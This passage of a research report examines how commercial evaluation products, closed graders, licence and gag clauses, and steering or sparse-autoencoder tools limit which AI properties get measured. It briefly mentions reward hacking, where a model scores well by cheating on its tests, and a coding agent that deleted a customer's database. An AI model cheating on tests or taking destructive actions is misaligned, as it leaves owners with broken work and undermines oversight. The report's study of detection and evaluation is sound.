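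OpenAI's money affected the scope of Epoch's work by helping to create a large new test. But the test measures mathematical ability, which is not an alignment property, and there is no evidence that Epoch gave up an alignment test to work on it. Other funders have since supported different parts of the project. Epoch AI's *Support us*, for example, lists a grant from Schmidt Sciences for a pilot based on unsolved problems.

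OpenAI's access to the questions creates a separate concern about scores, because a developer could train a model on problems it has seen. Epoch can check for this by comparing a model's results on the 250 visible questions with its results on the 50 hidden ones. If the model truly solves half of each set, and the two sets are equally hard, chance alone will produce a gap with a standard error of

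√(0.25/250 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.077.

A gap would usually have to exceed about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The hidden questions would therefore reveal serious cheating but could miss a modest advantage.

### A simulated market with a paid evaluator

Dave and colleagues simulated the AI industry because researchers cannot easily test different payment rules on the real one. The simulation has six AI developers, one evaluator, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, the press and several kinds of funder. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator scores them on 13 benchmarks. Consumers choose partly by those scores, but their satisfaction depends on what the models can really do.

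The researchers used this market to study evaluator capture, the risk that an evaluator becomes less useful to everyone else because it depends on money from the developers it evaluates. In the version of the market with capture, developers pay to submit several variants and keep the best score. Paying developers also get early information about new benchmarks, which closes 70% of the gap between their guesses about what the benchmarks reward and the truth. Some of these developers have wealthy parent companies that help pay the fees.

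Dave and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times with developers that followed fixed rules. They also ran a version in which language models made the strategic decisions, but that version had only two matched pairs of runs with and without capture.

The two methods gave opposite results on whether capture would make the market more concentrated. The researchers measured concentration by adding the squares of the companies' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. Capture raised this total by 0.041 when decisions followed fixed rules and lowered it by 0.029 when language models made the decisions. Both results are uncertain, because a difference as large as the first would occur by chance about one time in five if capture had no effect, and the second comes from two pairs of runs.

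Another result went against the researchers' hypothesis that capture would shift customers towards developers that invest in safety. A simulated developer called Apex gained an average of 8.1 percentage points of market share but cut the share of its budget spent on safety by 2.2 points. Dave and colleagues attribute the gain to Apex being well placed to use the extra submissions. The gap between published scores and consumers' satisfaction widened slightly in both pairs of runs, as one would expect if developers were reporting their luckiest scores.

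The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and they chose some settings to make the effects easier to see. The simulation is also limited for studying blind spots because it used the same 13 benchmarks with and without capture. A captured evaluator could therefore inflate scores but could not drop a property that its customers disliked. Safety was one of six dimensions, and neither honesty nor sycophancy had its own. Dave and colleagues outline a study of benchmark sponsorship, based on FrontierMath, but have not run it.

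### Can competition reward independence and breadth?

An evaluation is worth less if nobody trusts it, so evaluation companies have a commercial reason to protect their independence. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an opinion piece from the investment research firm Sacra, suggests that companies using models from several developers may leave Promptfoo for neutral rivals. Promptfoo's founders seem to have anticipated this, since they promised to keep supporting many developers' models. Anthropic handed over Petri for a similar reason.

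Competition can also lead companies to measure new properties. Arena released its Alignment Index while it was selling evaluations, and Apollo put deception and security in the same commercial product. Hobbhahn expects more of this because failures that researchers had only predicted began to appear in real systems in late 2024. Some ordinary customers have now experienced such failures, as when a coding agent on Replit deleted a database. Incidents like this increase the buyer's share of the harm, so buyers may start paying for tests that previously had no market. Public embarrassment, like OpenAI's over the GPT-4o update, can give developers a similar incentive.

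These are good reasons to doubt that commercial tools will always neglect alignment. But customers can find out who owns a vendor much more easily than they can notice a missing test, so competition should do more to keep vendors independent than to broaden what they test. Recent sales of Promptfoo's rivals give this some support. Agent Security Index compared six commercial red-teaming platforms, and three had been bought or had agreed to a sale by November 2026. Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX, one of the neutral alternatives that Sacra names, in 2025, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode a year later. Both buyers are cybersecurity companies. A customer who left Promptfoo for SPLX would get a vendor that no AI developer owns, but the vendor's new owner would still be mainly a security business.

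## How closed tools and contracts limit what can be measured or published

Promptfoo's code is public, but many AI tools run only on their owners' computers, where the owners can change them, shut them down or hide how they work. Companies can also write contracts that limit what people may test and publish.

### A grader that changed without notice

The best-documented example in AI is Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Since 2017, it has scored the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers used the scores to moderate readers' comments, and AI researchers used them to grade language models' output.

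*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to remove toxic text from training data in 29. The tool was free, worked in 18 languages and returned a single number. Once it was part of well-known benchmarks, researchers also needed it to compare their results with earlier ones.

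One of those benchmarks, RealToxicityPrompts, contains about 100,000 sentences, each split into an opening for a language model to continue and the original ending. Its designers had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same openings with Perspective in February 2023, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The whole drop came from changes to Perspective.

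HELM, a Stanford University benchmark, had a related problem because it kept each model's original score as newer models joined the list. Suppose HELM scored model A with an old version of the grader, *g₁*, and model B with a new version, *g₂*. The published difference between them is

*g₂(B) − g₁(A) = [g₂(B) − g₂(A)] + [g₂(A) − g₁(A)]*

The first bracket is the difference a single grader would find between the two models, and the second is the change in the grader. A reader who has only the published scores cannot separate the two brackets.

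Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models then in HELM. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. The ranking runs from least to most toxic, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. HELM was only about six months old at the time. However, rescoring had little effect on the least toxic models, and some of the changes in score were small.

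Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its grader. Insults change, and an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, a failure that Jigsaw published. But users could not stay on an old version, and they often had no way of knowing when a new one arrived. Jigsaw ran an announcement group but said it could not cover every update.

Perspective affected what researchers measured as well as how accurately they measured it. Hartmann and colleagues describe studies of hate speech, political incivility and AI safety that used its toxicity score without acknowledging that toxicity is a different property. In one test on tweets from members of Congress, the score matched human judgements of incivility poorly at every cut-off, with a best F1 score of 0.33 out of 1 (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). When researchers substitute one property for another in this way, the property they intended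 to study can go unmeasured, as with a mislabelled honesty score.

Using the same tool to filter training data and grade the finished model can also hide flaws that the filtering caused. Perspective wrongly flagged African-American English more often than other text, so filtering with it removed a disproportionate amount of that dialect. The resulting model may understand the dialect less well, but its toxicity score does not measure this. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on published studies and did not measure the combined effect. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

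### When the service closes

Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The company says that AI has advanced and demand for this kind of standalone tool has fallen.

After that date, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements or score a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new grader on those texts and compare its scores with Perspective's, but they cannot use the archive to score anything a model writes in 2027.

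The free alternatives each have drawbacks. Detoxify is open, but its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into 13 fixed categories and directs users to its latest model, which OpenAI can replace. Users can download and permanently keep Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but both take their definition of harmful content from a written instruction. Two laboratories can therefore compare scores only if they record and share the exact wording.

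Perspective's closure could narrow or widen what researchers measure. They may stop testing for toxicity in languages that the alternatives handle badly, or they may replace the single score with separate tests for hate speech, incivility and other properties, which Hartmann and colleagues would prefer. Both outcomes are conjecture until researchers have worked without Perspective for a while.

### What outsiders cannot see inside a model

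When a chatbot declines to answer a dangerous question, the model may have refused, a separate filter may have caught the question, or the interface may have cut off the reply. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an outside researcher often cannot tell which of these happened. Only a refusal by the model is evidence about the model's own behavior, and a company that builds another product on the same model may not get the filter.

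Outside researchers often need a copy of the model that will not change during a study, and sometimes a version from before its safety training. They may also need its logits, the raw numbers from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next word. These make rare behaviour much cheaper to study. If a model gives a particular one-word answer once in 1,000 replies, somebody with the logits can calculate that from a single run. Somebody who sees only the replies needs about

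ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

of them for a 95% chance of seeing the answer even once.

Companies that use another company's AI system often lack this information too, so they cannot pass it on to an evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) gives the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data from its algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. A bank that buys a chatbot could be in the same position if a regulator asked how the underlying model behaves.

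### Database licences and the DeWitt clause

A contract can prevent people from publishing a result even if they are able to measure it. In 1982, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, began comparing the speed of commercial databases, and Oracle's was one of the slow ones. According to Databricks (2021), a later competitor of Oracle, the company responded with a licence term that banned publishing benchmarks of its product.

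By DeWitt's own account, in a paper with a Microsoft colleague (DeWitt and Levine, *Not just correct, but correct and fast*), all the other database vendors except IBM added similar terms, which became known as DeWitt clauses. Customers could still test a database privately, but they could not tell one another what they found. Researchers presumably also had less reason to invent tests whose results they could not publish.

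Jim Gray, another database researcher, persuaded vendors to supply results by promising not to name them. His 1985 article proposed a test that imitated a bank deposit or withdrawal, and it listed the products under nicknames. A product nicknamed "Lean and Mean" completed 400 transactions a second, while "Funny" completed one. Vendors recognised their own products and began competing to improve their numbers.

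In 1988, Gray encouraged two colleagues to start the Transaction Processing Performance Council, a group of hardware and software vendors. The council set rules for running tests, calculating costs and publishing results, which let buyers compare named products. In 1993 it made independent audits compulsory. The state of the art rose from 100 transactions a second in 1985 to 10,000 by 1995, partly because hardware improved. The DeWitt clause contributed to the council's creation, but the main reason was vendors' competing claims.

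The council did not get rid of the clause. In 2008, DeWitt and Levine wrote that the major vendors other than IBM still required permission to publish benchmarks. Vendors supplied the official results, and customers could almost never reproduce them. Some vendors may have entered versions of their products tuned for the test. Customers may also have lacked the skill to set up a database properly, which is a fair reason for a vendor to worry about what customers publish.

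The council's tests also left some kinds of work unmeasured. Gray's article had included tests of sorting and of scanning large files, but marketing teams preferred a single number. For about ten years, the mainstream vendors concentrated on simple transactions and mostly neglected complex queries, such as those a company uses to analyse its sales. DeWitt and Levine say that methods for planning such queries hardly improved. Teradata, which specialised in this work, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses. This account comes from people who took part and has no comparison group, but it is a close historical match for the worry about AI, because better rules made one measurement more trustworthy and may have drawn attention away from another.

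Competition later led vendors to change their terms, which the council had not done. Databricks removed the clause in 2021, and its rival Snowflake made a similar change soon afterwards, according to the software company Cube.

### Gag clauses in health-record contracts

American hospitals had a more dangerous version of this problem with electronic health records, the software that doctors use to read notes and order drugs. A confusing screen can lead to the wrong dose. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) identified confidentiality clauses as one reason so little was known about these risks, because they could prevent users from sharing a screenshot of a dangerous design. Its other reasons included the lack of safety measures and of a central place to report problems.

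Critics called these terms gag clauses. In 2015, Politico obtained 11 contracts between vendors and health systems, and ten had terms that could stop users from disclosing large amounts of information. Vendors replied that the terms protected intellectual property and were rarely invoked, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts*. Lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of such contracts said they had never seen a true ban on criticism, but accepted that a complaint could still breach a contract's confidentiality or intellectual property terms, according to RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015).

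For *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, Khairat, Coleman and colleagues (2018) surveyed people who worked with electronic health record (EHR) systems, and 63% said they could not publish screenshots. One hospital executive had a vendor document that explained the restrictions but was not allowed to share it. Only 126 of about 3,000 people contacted gave usable answers, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Some users of in-house and open-source systems also reported restrictions, so commercial vendors were not the only cause.

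A federal rule against gag clauses took effect in 2020 under the 21st Century Cures Act. Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, vendors may not restrict discussion of a product's usability, security or compatibility with other systems, or of users' experiences with it. Nor may they stop anyone from disclosing confidential information to report a safety hazard to a government agency. Until vendors had removed existing gag clauses from their contracts, they had to tell customers every year that they would not enforce them. The rule covers only certified products, as ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains.

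The rule gave users new rights, but researchers do not seem to have published many more screenshots. A 2023 study by Bapna, Miller and Ratwani found screenshots in 7.6% of articles on usability and safety before the rule and 7.5% after it. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) reports that the share of articles that would have benefited from a screenshot nearly doubled over the same period. Researchers may not have known about the change, or their hospitals and journals may have remained cautious. These figures cover only screenshots, so they do not show whether more people reported hazards to the government.

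A copy of this rule for AI would not cover much of what alignment researchers need. The rule still lets vendors restrict the disclosure of anything users do not see, which in AI would include a model's internal activity. It also lets them restrict the disclosure of what people learn only from testing a product before release, although users can discuss the product once it is on the market. Many third-party evaluators do their most important work before release.

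### Terms of use and publication in AI

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that leading AI developers' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws in their models. Such terms help deter misuse, but a researcher who tries to get dangerous output for a safety test looks much like a user who wants the output. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and others feared lawsuits.

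Concern about how a company will react could influence which properties researchers test. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study milder attacks, or attacks that use text instead of images or tools, because these are less likely to provoke a company. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who do this research, so it shows that some felt this pressure but not how many studies it changed.

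Evaluators invited by developers have more access, but on the developers' terms. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models and allowed very little time for tests. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR, which now has staff working inside the company, would publish the results of its risk assessments.

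AI model developers impose these restrictions. A company that sells evaluation software could use a DeWitt clause in its licence to stop customers from revealing what its tests miss, but that is conjecture.

### Reasons for secrecy and proposals for protection

Developers have serious reasons to keep some things private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious users, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Test makers also have a reason to keep their questions private, since published questions could end up in developers' training data.

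Each of these reasons justifies only some kinds of secrecy. A test maker can hide its questions and still publish the definition of the property, the grader's version number and the date of any change. Publishing these details would have prevented much of the confusion over Perspective. Guardrails are a harder case because a full list of what a guardrail checks would also help an attacker find what it does not check.

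Several proposals would protect researchers without making everything public. Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Universities or nonprofits could decide who qualifies, so that developers could not favour researchers they like. Legal protection was still a proposal in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended it for researchers and auditors who meet set conditions. They noted that developers could make similar promises by contract without waiting for a law.

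Existing legal protections for researchers are narrow. Under US Department of Justice guidelines, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still close researchers' accounts. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes exemptions in copyright law that allow limited research on protected systems. Researchers who test whether a chatbot leaks data probably have a stronger claim to protection under the Justice Department's guidelines than those who test whether it flatters people. If so, this gives researchers another reason to study security before other alignment properties, though no one has shown that it affects their choices.

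For formal evaluations, Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. The company and a body that oversees evaluators would get the full report. Regulators would also get it when the company had to fix something, and the public would get a statement of the results and their limits. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company withheld evidence the evaluator needed, the evaluator could report that it could not assess the property, so there would be a record of the missing measurement.

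## What steering software can and cannot detect

Most of the tests described so far evaluate what a model writes. Steering software works on the numbers inside the model as it writes, and can often measure a property as well as change it. This could reveal things that don't show in the model's replies. But the software only works for properties for which somebody has found an internal signal, and it is easy to mistake a missing signal for a missing property.

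### Finding a direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called its activity and written *h*. To steer a model, researchers collect examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, run the model on both sets, and record *h* each time. They subtract the second set's average from the first set's to get a direction, *v*. While the model generates a reply, the software replaces *h* with

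*h + αv*

A positive *α* should produce more of the behaviour and a negative *α* less. The software can also use the same direction to detect the behaviour. It multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adds the results. A high total suggests that the behaviour is present.

This example uses two numbers, though a real layer has thousands. Suppose two flattering replies have activity (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3), and two frank replies have (2, 1) and (4, 3), which average (3, 2). The direction *v* is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). The flattering average scores 6 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 21 and the frank average scores 11, so the midpoint, 16, is a sensible dividing line. A new reply with activity (5, 3) scores 18 and counts as flattering. If the software steers with *α* = −1, the activity becomes (2, 2), which scores 8.

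Training a steering method on examples of a behaviour is cheap for anyone who can run a model and read its internal activity. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, used 144 training examples for each concept, which cost less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept. A vendor would struggle to control a method this cheap, but users have to name a behaviour before they can collect examples of it.

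### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for properties that nobody has named in advance. An autoencoder of this kind is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few building blocks:

*h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ*

Each *d* is a direction, called a feature, and each *z* is how active that feature is. In the two-number example, (5, 3) could be 3 × (1, 1) plus 2 × (1, 0). Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and the use of many features at once, so most *z*s are zero for any given piece of text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for one layer of a small model, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

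The features come without names. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual method for labelling them. A language model reads passages in which a feature was very active, slightly active or inactive, and writes a description of the feature. It then predicts from that description how active the feature will be in new passages. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

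People can disagree about what a signal means even after studying it closely. In 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, revisited an old image-recognition model in which one neuron responded to both cars and cats. He argued that the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, and that researchers had wrongly seen such neurons as hopelessly complex. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), some researchers were delighted, but Chris Potts, one of AxBench's designers, thought the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

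### What a tool leaves out

A steering product, like a genotyping chip, has fixed content. Its makers choose which models it supports, which features it extracts, which labels it shows and which behaviours have a ready-made control. Evidence from free tools suggests that the choices of models, features and labels matter.

Researchers tend to study models that already have tools. To reduce training, Wu and colleagues preferred models with existing autoencoders and chose two from Google's Gemma 2 family. They left out a larger Gemma 2 model because its list of labelled features was not public. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) still used the same two models. This is a documented case of a toolmaker's choices affecting what researchers test, although Google gave the tools away. If an alignment property appears only in more capable models, research on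 these two will miss it.

An autoencoder can also miss a feature that a model has. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activity made from 3,200 features they had chosen. In their more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. If real models resemble this artificial data, a product's list of features is especially likely to omit rare behaviour such as sabotage.

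Feature labels further limit what steering software can detect. Many researchers get their labels from Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can type in a sentence and see which features activate. Wu and colleagues warn that its automatic labels often describe particular words and miss abstract ideas. AxBench's 500 concepts nevertheless come from Neuronpedia's list, and Yang and colleagues used the same source. Both benchmarks therefore mainly measure how well steering works on the kinds of concept that the labelling method could describe, and the results may be weak evidence about honesty or willingness to be corrected.

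### Properties with no clean direction

The fourth choice, which behaviours get a control, depends partly on which ones anyone can steer. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues tried to find directions for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, in three open models. They found working directions for 52 behaviours in two of the models and 47 in the third. A language model acting as judge could still score text for the remaining 15 to 20 behaviours. But a vendor that offered controls only for the working directions would omit those behaviours, and a customer might then assume there was nothing to measure. It is unknown whether any vendor's customers have made this mistake.

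A search may also fail because of the researchers' settings. In two of the models, the team found a working direction for a tendency to verify things, but in the third they could not find a usable range of strengths for it.

Averaging can hide a property too. Suppose flattery comes in two forms, so that half of the flattering replies have activity (5, 2) and the other half have (1, 2), while all the frank replies have (3, 2). Both sets average (3, 2), so *v* is (0, 0) and the method finds nothing, even though no flattering reply has the same activity as a frank one. Someone who studied the two forms separately would find a direction for each.

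A vendor could offer a detector for a behaviour it cannot control. Ong and colleagues trained a detector, called a probe, for every behaviour, including those they could not steer. But in each model, only 37 to 46 of the 67 probes were accurate enough across different kinds of conversation for the team to use in its main analysis. Reading the replies was still the safer way to measure the other behaviours.

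### How reliable the tools are

Wu and colleagues compared detection and steering directly. For detection, they measured how often a passage containing a concept scored higher than one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, on how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. They combined the ratings so that a low rating on any one greatly lowered the overall score.

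| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The simplest internal methods were excellent at detection but poor at steering, so a vendor's list of effective controls is a bad guide to what its software could detect. The last two rows show that choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

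Better labels can also help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using the tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering with autoencoders worked almost as well as a common form of light retraining, but not as well as a written instruction. However, they ignored rarely used tags and kept only the 50 best matches at a time. Their result shows that some features work well when correctly labelled, but it does not extend to rare or subtle properties.

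In the test closest to an alignment property, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried in 2025 to detect whether a user meant harm, even when the request was disguised. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with disguises the detectors had not seen. A probe that read the model's raw activity scored above 0.999 on a 0-to-1 scale. No single autoencoder feature could even fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar examples.

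The model contained information about harmful intent, but a user who relied on the autoencoder alone would have had a much weaker detector. Extra training on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the autoencoders failed to learn the concept or the model has no single concept of harmful intent. They moved their research away from autoencoders but found them useful for checking data. One feature showed that the harmless training examples included questions and the harmful ones did not, a difference that any detector could have used to tell them apart.

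Simpler methods might have found that flaw too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results without autoencoders when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). They also report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simple alternatives, even under difficult conditions.

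Customers may not be able to detect these problems from standard quality scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values, and these scored almost as well as normal ones. They got 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted the features, compared with 0.90, and 0.73 for making precise edits, compared with 0.72. A vendor could truthfully advertise high scores for a set of features that the model does not really use.

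The choice of side effects to measure can also change which method looks best. AxBench checks whether steering makes replies less relevant or less fluent, and a recent steering method called A-PSR beats written instructions on its overall score. Yang and colleagues measured 11 possible side effects, including losses in mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness. No steering method they tested had a stronger effect than written instructions without also doing more damage.

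In their tests in other languages, directions computed from the difference between averages, using English examples, introduced the chosen concept about as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. But the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 2. A customer who tested the control only in English would not have seen this increase.

### Paid tools, free tools and access

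Goodfire, one of the best-funded companies in this business, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). It sells Silico, which has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

Goodfire also publishes research on alignment properties. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes to detect reward hacking in real time. A coding agent that cheats on its tests leaves its owner with broken software. This research therefore fits the idea that vendors concentrate on failures that hurt the buyer, though one example cannot establish a pattern.

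The main free alternative is Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained them for every layer of two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of a larger one. Neuronpedia provides labels for many of the features. Longterm Wiki lists a successor, Gemma Scope 2. Researchers who already know what they want to measure can build their own directions from examples, and Wu and colleagues released a large collection of such directions.

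Commercial tools could let more people measure what happens inside models. Lieberum and colleagues say that the cost of training a full set of autoencoders limits research outside industry. One autoencoder is affordable, and Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on a single chip. Covering every layer of a large model costs much more, but a vendor can spread that cost over many customers. It can also employ specialists that a hospital or a small university group could not. The benefit is greatest for models whose internals are open to outsiders, but the internals of most leading models are closed.

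Open models also make a vendor's claims easier to check. In September 2026, the nonprofit Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes. Ai2 publishes its models along with their training data and methods, so other researchers can use the same materials to look for problems that Goodfire missed.

Easier access can still concentrate research on one method. Smith and colleagues, who helped create Gemma Scope, suspected that interpretability researchers had invested too much in autoencoders. Such a concentration would resemble the spread of the standardised packages Fujimura described. Google's free tools may have contributed, but early successes and hopes of a breakthrough also attracted researchers. It is not known how many researchers have started measuring models' internals because of a commercial product.

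### Selling the diagnosis and the correction

Goodfire's funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes opening up models to "understand and edit" them. A company that does both has a conflict of interest. It earns more from finding a fault it can fix than one it can't, so it has less reason to look for faults with no known remedy. After selling a correction, it also has a reason to report that the correction worked. These incentives follow from the business model, but there is no evidence that Goodfire has acted on them.

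If diagnosis and steering were separated, a firm that could only diagnose would lose one of the best ways to check its diagnoses. Suppose a feature labelled "flattery" is active whenever a model flatters someone. The feature might still be a by-product, such as a signal for cheerful language. If turning it down makes the model less flattering, the label becomes more credible. Jørgensen and Hansen value steering because it tests whether a feature causes the behaviour in its label.

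Investors and possible buyers can also create conflicts of interest. Goodfire is one of the four outside assessors working inside OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, a rival developer. Goodfire could therefore be assessing a company that might later buy it, while being partly owned by that company's competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four organisations credible, and Goodfire's expertise is a sensible reason to choose it. Readers of its findings would still want to know whether a sale was under discussion at the time.

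### Checking a correction with the same feature

Even an honest vendor can get a misleading result if it uses one direction both to steer a model and to check the outcome. After steering, the score along *v* at the same layer is

*(h + αv) · v = h · v + α(v · v)*

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the flattery example, *v · v* is 3² + 1² = 10. Steering with *α* = −1 must therefore lower the score by exactly 10, from 18 to 8, whatever the model writes next. A dashboard that relied on this score would report success every time.

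A useful check on steering needs evidence the steering does not produce automatically. The simplest option is to have people, or a separate model, judge the replies without knowing which came from the steered model. An independent probe at a later layer could also help, because the change has to pass through the layers in between.

The checks also need to cover behaviours other than the one being steered. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. Some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite ways. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A control sold for honesty could therefore reduce another desirable property without the vendor noticing.

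Similarity between steering directions predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of their variation. A direction that looked unrelated to the one for refusing requests could still change how often the model refused. Ong and colleagues did better with a method that estimates how a change will travel through later layers. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

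Those results depend on a language model's judgement of the replies. A second model gave very similar scores, but human ratings in a blind check matched the first model's ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. The forecasts also cover only the 67 behaviours on the researchers' list, so a vendor using the method would still have to decide which side effects to look for.

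## How products become standards and legal requirements

A customer who dislikes one vendor's list of tests can use another tool, as long as nobody requires that list. A requirement can develop gradually. Many people start using the same measure because it is convenient, then agree on a method so that they can compare results. A standards body may publish the method, and a large buyer, a journal or a government may then require it. After that, a company that prefers a different test has to pay for both.

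### How microarrays became regulated

DNA microarrays went through most of this process. *Making a New Technology Work* (Rogers and Cambrosio, 2008) uses them to illustrate the claim that a laboratory invention becomes a clinical tool only when regulatory arrangements ensure that people use it reliably and consistently.

Companies helped write the standards for microarray data from the beginning. Affymetrix, Stanford University and the European Bioinformatics Institute were among the founders of MGED, a society that started drafting them in 1999. MGED's scientists then persuaded journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet* to require certain details from anyone publishing microarray results, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*.

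The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) got involved because drug companies were using microarray data to support their applications. It invited companies to submit data voluntarily and tried to reproduce their results. *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* (Xu, Thakkar and colleagues, 2016) reports that even slight changes in statistical method could produce substantially different results. In 2005 the agency began leading a consortium to investigate. According to *Cross-platform comparability of microarray technology*, its members included the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Affymetrix, Illumina and university laboratories. The consortium's first project helped the FDA write guidance for drug companies on submitting this kind of data.

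After a letter from the FDA, Roche said it would sell its microarrays only for research until it could seek approval for diagnostic use (The Gray Sheet's *Roche Outlines ASR, Microarray Changes Made In Response To FDA Letter*). Hospital laboratories that made their own tests had more freedom. The FDA chose to regulate the ingredients they bought instead of the finished tests, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Cancer Biomarkers* (2007).

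The manufacturers, scientists and regulators all had influence, but they used most of it to set rules for reporting results and checking their quality. These rules did not specify which genes to measure. In the clinic, commercial products had more effect on that choice. Bourret, Keating and Cambrosio studied two large trials, one in North America and one in Europe, each designed to validate a genetic test for breast cancer that was already on sale. In each case, the company had chosen the test's genes before the trial began.

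### The MLCommons hazard list

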